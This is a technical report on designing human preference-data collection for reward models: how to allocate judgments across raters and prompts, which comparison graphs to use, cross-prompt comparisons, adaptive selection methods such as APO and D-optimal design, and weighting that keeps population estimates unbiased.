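Spreading judgments at random over many raters and prompts usually works best for estimating an average over many prompts or training a reward model on average preferences. Other goals need repeated judgments that random allocation rarely produces, such as many people judging the same prompt or one person judging it twice.

This advice is based on theory, simulation and results from other fields. No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on human judgments that differ only in which rater judged which prompt. The closest experiment is Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test on HH-RLHF, which varied how well simulated raters' objectives matched the prompts.

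### Eight ways to spend 12,000 judgments

The examples below use the same illustrative variances as before: 0.1 for raters, 0.2 for prompts and 0.7 for everything else.

In a crossed design, every rater judges the same prompts. With 12,000 judgments, 120 people could each judge the same 100 prompts. The collector can then see how opinion divides on each prompt and directly compare any two raters or prompts. But the average over all prompts has a standard error of 0.054, compared with 0.016 when the judgments are spread over 1,000 raters and 2,400 prompts. Raters may also tire before they reach the hundredth prompt.

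A batch design is the easiest to run, because each group of raters needs only one list. For example, 200 groups of five could each judge 12 prompts, covering 2,400 in total. If people join groups at random, the overall average is as precise as under random allocation. Comparing scores between batches is harder, because chance differences in how generously raters score typically shift all 12 averages in a batch by about 0.14 in the same direction. If the collector recruits the groups in different months or from different places, the shift may be systematic.

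In simple random allocation, software might randomly draw 12 of 2,400 prompts for each of 1,000 raters. Each prompt would get five judgments on average, but about 16 would get none and 80 would get only one. Dealing prompts from a shuffled list, and reshuffling when it runs out, avoids this without requiring more judgments. Random allocation supports unbiased averages but provides little information about any one prompt. It fails if raters can skip or swap prompts, because the gaps are then no longer random.

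Balanced incomplete blocks work better with topics than with individual prompts. With seven topics in the seven-booklet design, each rater judges four prompts from each of three topics, and about 143 of the 1,000 raters judge both topics in any pair. The design requires sensible topic labels and raters who are competent in all three of their topics. If only programmers can judge coding prompts, a third of the judgments on every other topic will also come from programmers, and the analyst will have to reweight those judgments.

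Anchor prompts can be added to any of these schemes. They give precise results on a few prompts and make separate groups of raters comparable. If each rater spends two of 12 judgments on anchors, a sixth of all judgments go to them. Anchors are misleading if they don't resemble the other prompts.

Designers can also combine a few heavily used raters with many lightly used ones. Suppose 20 people judge 300 prompts each from a pool of 2,000, and 600 people judge ten each. Every prompt gets three judgments from each kind of rater. Any two heavy raters share about 45 prompts, so the analyst can compare their standards closely, and each light rater's ten judgments can be compared with 30 from heavy raters on the same prompts. Recruiting these 620 people also costs less than recruiting 1,000. But because 20 people supply half the data, a plain average reduces the variance due to differences between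 raters only as much as 77 equally active raters would. An estimate for the population should therefore give the light raters most of the weight.

With planned repeats, raters judge some prompts again after a delay. This separates lasting tastes from momentary noise and gives some information about how strongly raters prefer one response over another. Repeats add no new raters or prompts, and they fail if raters remember their first answers.

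Adaptive allocation uses earlier judgments to decide what to ask next. It can save many judgments, but the collector has to update a model between rounds and keep careful records.

The table summarises how well each scheme serves different goals, assuming random assignment of raters wherever the scheme allows it.

| Scheme | Average over all prompts | Opinion on one prompt | Relations between topics | Comparing raters' standards | Strength of preference, from choices | Main evidence |
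|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Weak, few prompts | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little | Theory |
| Batches | Strong | Weak | Only within a batch | Weak between batches | Little | Theory, questionnaire simulation |
| Simple random | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Little | Theory |
| Balanced topic blocks | Strong | Weak | Strong | Fair | Little | Educational testing |
| Anchors plus random | Strong | Strong on anchors | Fair | Strong between groups | Little | Examinations, theory |
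| Heavy and light raters | Fair, with weights | Weak | Strong for heavy raters | Strong | Little | Theory |
| Planned repeats | Slightly weaker | Weak | Fair | Fair | Some, or more with many repeats | Theory, simulation |
| Adaptive | Needs recorded probabilities | Strong where it concentrates | Varies | Usually ignored | Little | Simulated labels, one survey experiment |

### Three questionnaire designs compared

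A simulation published in 2018 tested how much the pattern of missing answers matters when an analyst later fills them in. It used data from 5,611 US students on 34 measures from the PISA 2006 background questionnaire, such as age, gender and confidence in science. The researchers first filled the gaps in the original data, then deleted answers as if each student had received a shorter questionnaire.

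All three designs kept 15 measures for everyone and rotated the other 19:

- The two-form design split the 19 into groups of nine and ten, and each student answered one group.
- The three-form design, which PISA used in 2012, split them into three groups, and each student answered two.
- The partially balanced design used 19 forms of nine or ten measures each. Every pair of measures appeared together on three, four or five forms.

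The researchers then filled the gaps by predictive mean matching, which copies an answer from a student with a similar predicted answer. In one method, they filled the gaps once and drew five plausible values of science ability for each student. In the other, they filled the gaps five times and drew five plausible values each time, for a total of 25 per student. Both methods used preliminary ability estimates to fill the gaps, so that the imputation would not weaken the relation between ability and background.

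The average science score was virtually the same under every design and method. Correlations among the background measures were most accurate with three forms, less accurate with the partially balanced design and least accurate with two forms. The imputation method made little difference to their accuracy. Correlations between the background measures and science ability were about equally accurate in all six conditions.

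The researchers also used the background measures to predict science ability in a regression, and compared the coefficients with those from the complete data. For this comparison, they measured bias in standard deviations of the science score.

| | Two forms | Partially balanced | Three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated answers missing | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Pairs of rotated measures that no student answered together | 90 of 171 | 0 | 0 |
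| Coefficients with bias of at most 0.08, questionnaire completed once | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Coefficients with bias of at most 0.08, completed five times | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Coefficients whose variance more than doubled, completed once | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Coefficients whose variance more than doubled, completed five times | 50% | 47% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the design affected bias more than the imputation method did. The second method has larger variances in the last row because it accounts for uncertainty about the missing answers. Filling in those answers only once hides that uncertainty.

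The three-form design had an unfair advantage because it kept two-thirds of the rotated answers, while the other two designs kept half. Comparing those two is fairer, but the regression gives little evidence that the partially balanced design is better than the two-form design. The percentages are consistent with 30 coefficients, in which case the partially balanced design estimated only two or three more of them accurately. The difference in correlations is more convincing because it has a clear cause. In the two-form design, nobody answered measures from both groups, so the imputation had to infer the 90 relations between the groups indirectly.

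In preference collection, the two-form design is equivalent to two batches with shared anchors. It did worst even though its two forms shared 15 measures. Anchors can therefore put two groups of raters on the same scale and still not show how preferences in one batch relate to those in the other.

### Which pairs should be compared?

The pattern of comparisons also limits how accurately a collector can rank AI models, or any other items. This pattern can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each model and a line between any two that raters compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the shape of this graph affects the error. If the graph splits into separate parts, no amount of data on those pairs can put all the models on one scale. Even among connected graphs, the error varies greatly.

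The simplest case is one where raters report the size of the difference between two models, with random error of variance σ². For each comparison i, let xᵢ be a list with 1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. With n comparisons of d models, define

L = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The expected squared error, added up over all the models' scores, is

(σ²/n) × (1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃ + … + 1/λ_d),

where λ₂ to λ_d are the non-zero eigenvalues of L. A small eigenvalue means that some pattern of differences between the models hardly affects any of the comparisons. If two groups of models are linked by a single pair, for example, only that pair measures the gap between the groups.

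The last column applies this formula to 100 models, with comparisons divided evenly among the lines in the graph.

| Pattern | Who is compared | How the error grows | Error for 100 models, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n | 1 |
| Star | One model with each of the others | d²/n | 2 |
| Barbell | Every pair within two equal groups, plus one pair between them | At least d³/n | 14 |
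| Ring | Each model with two neighbours | At least d³/n | 17 |
| Path | As the ring, but with one link missing | At least d³/n | 34 |

A ring would therefore need 17 times as many comparisons as the complete graph to reach the same accuracy. Shah and colleagues prove that the growth rates in the third column also hold for simple choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing among a few options at once doesn't change the best possible rate.

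Comparing every pair is unnecessary. An expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, has the same growth rate as the complete graph, and Shah and colleagues recommend expanders for small budgets. For 100 models, comparing each with six others takes 300 distinct pairs, while the complete graph has 4,950.

The barbell figures also assume that the linking pair gets no more judgments than any other pair. If it gets 5% of all judgments, the error falls from 14 times that of the complete graph to about 1.7 times. A leaderboard with separate groups of models could therefore improve a lot by sending a small share of its votes to the pairs that link the groups.

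The same mathematics applies to scores from raters who differ in severity if each judgment is treated as a line between a prompt and a rater. The chain of judges described earlier resembles the path, and spreading each rater's prompts widely avoids the bottlenecks in such a chain.

Shah and colleagues' model has no term for differences in taste between raters, and its results don't apply directly to reward models. In a typical training set, each response appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph consists of thousands of separate pairs. A reward model can still score all the responses because it uses their text to find similarities between them.

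### Comparing responses to different prompts

If a reward model relies on text, the two responses in a comparison don't need to answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes such cross-prompt comparisons. A rater might see a question about bread and a question about tax, each with an answer, and choose which question was answered better.

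The main argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that raters make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a variance of 1, and a rater picks the better of two responses with probability σ(gap), where the gap is their difference in quality. The rater will be right 67.5% of the time on average. If average quality also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, comparing responses to different prompts raises this to 72.5%.

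In simulations by Sun and colleagues, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts. For each of two datasets, the researchers used an existing reward model to simulate 40,000 judgments of responses from six language models. They then used the newly trained reward models to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

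Comparing responses across prompts helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within prompts often gave the reward model no useful information, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. The advantage largely disappeared when they paired the best and worst responses. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference collection could also benefit from comparisons across prompts.

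Real raters might not behave like the simulated one, which scored every response on a single scale. It isn't clear what it means for an answer about bread to be better than one about tax, and people may choose the topic they prefer. A rater's severity also may not cancel out when the two responses answer different prompts. Someone who is harsh about tax answers and lenient about recipes will tend to choose the bread answer whatever its quality. Until someone tests the method with people, a collector should try it only on a small, randomly assigned part of the data.

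### Choosing comparisons adaptively

Most developers choose prompts at random and accept that many judgments will add little. Active learning methods instead select the comparisons expected to improve the reward model most.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, introduced a method called APO. It describes each pair of responses by the difference z between their features, and calculates the model's uncertainty about the pair as

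√(zᵀV⁻¹z),

where V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs already judged, plus a small constant matrix to start with. Suppose raters have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit of length and one pair that differs by one unit of warmth. If the starting matrix adds 1 for each feature, the uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1 for another pair that differs in length and √(1/2) = 0.71 for another that differs in warmth. APO would ask about warmth next.

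In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of raters. A reward model trained on 5% of the available comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A language model trained with 10% chosen by APO beat one trained with a random 40% by 60 to 40. APO won by the same margin on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with 2,000 judgments for each method. In that test, the researchers deliberately made more than half of the candidate comparisons close, which they expected to hurt random selection. Both tests used small, old language models and simulated judgments.

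Das and colleagues, who measure failure by the worst prompt, also prove that random selection can fail badly. In their example, all prompts but one provide information about the same feature, and a small random sample will probably miss the other one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 judgments, the trained model has at least a 98% chance of choosing the wrong response to that prompt and losing 9.2 points. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001 points, so the result matters mainly to developers who care about rare failures.

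D-optimal design pursues a similar goal but fixes the probability of choosing each prompt before collection starts. In the version by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, raters rank several responses to each prompt. If π(i) is the probability of choosing prompt i and Aᵢ holds the feature differences between its responses, the method picks the probabilities that maximise

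log det( Σᵢ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ ).

Suppose 99 prompts have response pairs that differ only in length and one has a pair that differs only in warmth, with all differences the same size. Random selection would use 1% of judgments on the warmth pair, while D-optimal design would use half. In a linear model, switching from random selection to D-optimal design divides the variance of the estimated warmth effect by 50 and roughly doubles the variance of the estimated length effect.

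Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with d features, an optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 prompts. With ten features and 2,000 prompts, such a design could leave at least 1,945 prompts without judgments. This is efficient if the ten features describe everything raters care about. If they don't, no one will be able to tell from the data, because nobody judges the other prompts.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) adapts D-optimal design to neural reward models by using the features in the model's last layer. It weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of choosing one response over the other. A pair with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.048, about a fifth of the 0.25 for an even pair. In tests of eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models with two to eight billion parameters, the two D-optimal methods gave the best and most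 stable results. They did better still with small rounds of judgments and frequent retraining, and when a pair could combine responses to different prompts. An existing reward model again supplied all the judgments.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a larger saving in a simulation that ranked 100 items. A method based on Swiss chess tournaments, which pairs items likely to have close contests, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. Some of this gap may come from how they fitted the Bradley–Terry model or handled ties. They also found that counting each item's wins, after comparing every pair equally often, was much more efficient than the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs, even though a Bradley–Terry model ranks items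 in the same order as their wins when comparisons are complete and balanced and there are no ties. The simulation had no individual raters and did not train a reward model.

More recent work also varies the type of question. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes a method for picking the best few of many candidates, such as language models. The method can use cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find promising candidates, then comparisons to separate the strongest. It beat the few existing methods in simulations. Goldberger and Rudi also note that some older adaptive methods can do worse than equal allocation when the budget is small, so an adaptive rule will not necessarily beat a random one.

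### When raters are not interchangeable

The methods above for training reward models choose a comparison and accept an answer from any available rater. This can waste judgments when people disagree. If half the population firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B, the predicted chance of choosing A will stay near 0.5. A method that selects the least predictable comparisons will keep selecting pairs like this, although more judgments won't improve the reward model's estimate of the average preference. Those judgments could be useful for studying disagreement, but only if the dataset records who made them.

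Some adaptive methods model individuals. Haghtalab and colleagues choose each user's next comparison to build a representative leaderboard, while Wen and colleagues tested a method that estimates the value of another rater's label. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, go furthest in measuring individuals. They describe each person by a few hidden traits, then ask the question that should most reduce uncertainty about those traits. They use the fitted model to predict the person's answers to the remaining questions.

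In simulations based on a US election survey with 64,600 respondents and 38 questions, four traits were enough. The method could match the accuracy of ten random questions with five, and of 20 with nearly half as many. The top-ranked opening question was whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, because the answer helped predict opinions on many other issues.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a Facebook experiment in which about 4,200 people answered a 33-question survey in the method's order, and similar numbers answered in a random order or one chosen by an expert. The method's order improved predictions faster over the first few questions, though the other orders were catching up by the fifth. But with the method's order, more people quit at the first question and fewer stayed throughout. Three of its first four questions were among the five that its respondents skipped most, probably because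 they were controversial. Question order also changed some average answers by up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

The simpler version of the method asks everyone the same questions in the same order, so a ten-question survey would collect no new answers to 28 of the 38 questions. Estimates for those 28 would depend entirely on an earlier sample's answers. This is a serious limitation for preference collection, because new prompts have no earlier answers. The researchers tested how well they could predict individual answers and left population averages for future work.

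### Keeping population estimates possible

An adaptive rule changes each type of prompt's share of the data. Suppose 80% of people choose the concise response on nine-tenths of prompts, and 50% choose it on the other tenth. The true average across prompts is 77%. If the rule sends half of all judgments to the divisive tenth, the unweighted average of the judgments is 65%.

If the analyst knows the probability of selecting each prompt, inverse-probability weights bring the average back to 77%. The effective sample size is then 61% of the number of judgments.

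The correction requires every prompt to have had some chance of selection. APO always picks the pair with the highest uncertainty, so at each step one pair has a selection probability of 1 and all the others 0. D-optimal design produces selection probabilities, but many may be zero.

A simple solution is to choose the prompts for a tenth of the judgments at random and let the adaptive rule choose the rest. The random tenth gives an unbiased average by itself, and its prompts allow a fair test of the reward model. The collector should record the probability of each choice when making it, because a later version of the model will give different probabilities. If the system also chooses which rater to ask, it needs to record the probability of that choice too.

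### One way to combine the schemes

The following design is only an illustration. It collects 12 judgments from each of 1,000 raters and uses the resulting 12,000 judgments for several goals at once.

1. Shuffle a pool of 2,000 prompts and deal eight to each rater. The list runs out after 250 raters, so going through it four times gives every prompt four judgments.
2. Give each rater two of 20 anchor prompts, so that each anchor gets 100 raters. The anchors form 190 pairs. Five raters can take each pair, and the other 50 raters can take pairs that use each anchor five more times.
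3. Ask each rater to judge their two anchors again, preferably a few days later, with the order of the responses swapped.

The collector can use the eight pool judgments to estimate the average over all prompts, and they provide most of the variety for training a reward model. The anchors show how raters' opinions divide on 20 particular prompts. A group that makes up 16% of raters would have about 16 people judging each anchor, but fewer than one judging a typical pool prompt. Reusing the anchors next year can also help show whether raters' standards have changed.

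The repeats show how consistent people are. With 100 raters on each anchor, the repeats are enough to distinguish the 70/30 population discussed earlier from the uniform one, but not to estimate average utility in general.

The table compares this design with one that gives every rater 12 fresh prompts from a pool of 3,000, so that each prompt again gets four judgments. It assumes that the residual variance of 0.7 consists of 0.3 from momentary noise and 0.4 from lasting taste for particular prompts.

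| | Combined design | 12 fresh prompts per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 2,020 | 3,000 |
| Standard error, average over all prompts | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Standard error, average on an ordinary prompt | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standard error, average on an anchor, first judgments only | 0.09 | No anchors |
| Typical error in one rater's generosity | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Noise separated from lasting taste | Yes, with a standard error of about 0.01 | No |

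The overall average loses little precision because the number of raters stays the same. The larger drawback is having a third fewer prompts, and nobody has measured how much that would reduce a reward model's accuracy. A developer who only wants a reward model of average preferences might therefore prefer the fresh prompts.

The anchors don't help measure each rater's generosity here, because random allocation already links the raters well. They would help more if different vendors recruited the raters or if collection lasted for months.

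The repeats are most likely to go wrong. Many raters will remember their first answers if they make all 12 judgments in one short session, but if the repeats are in a second session, some raters won't return. The collector should check whether the raters who return gave different first-session answers from those who don't.
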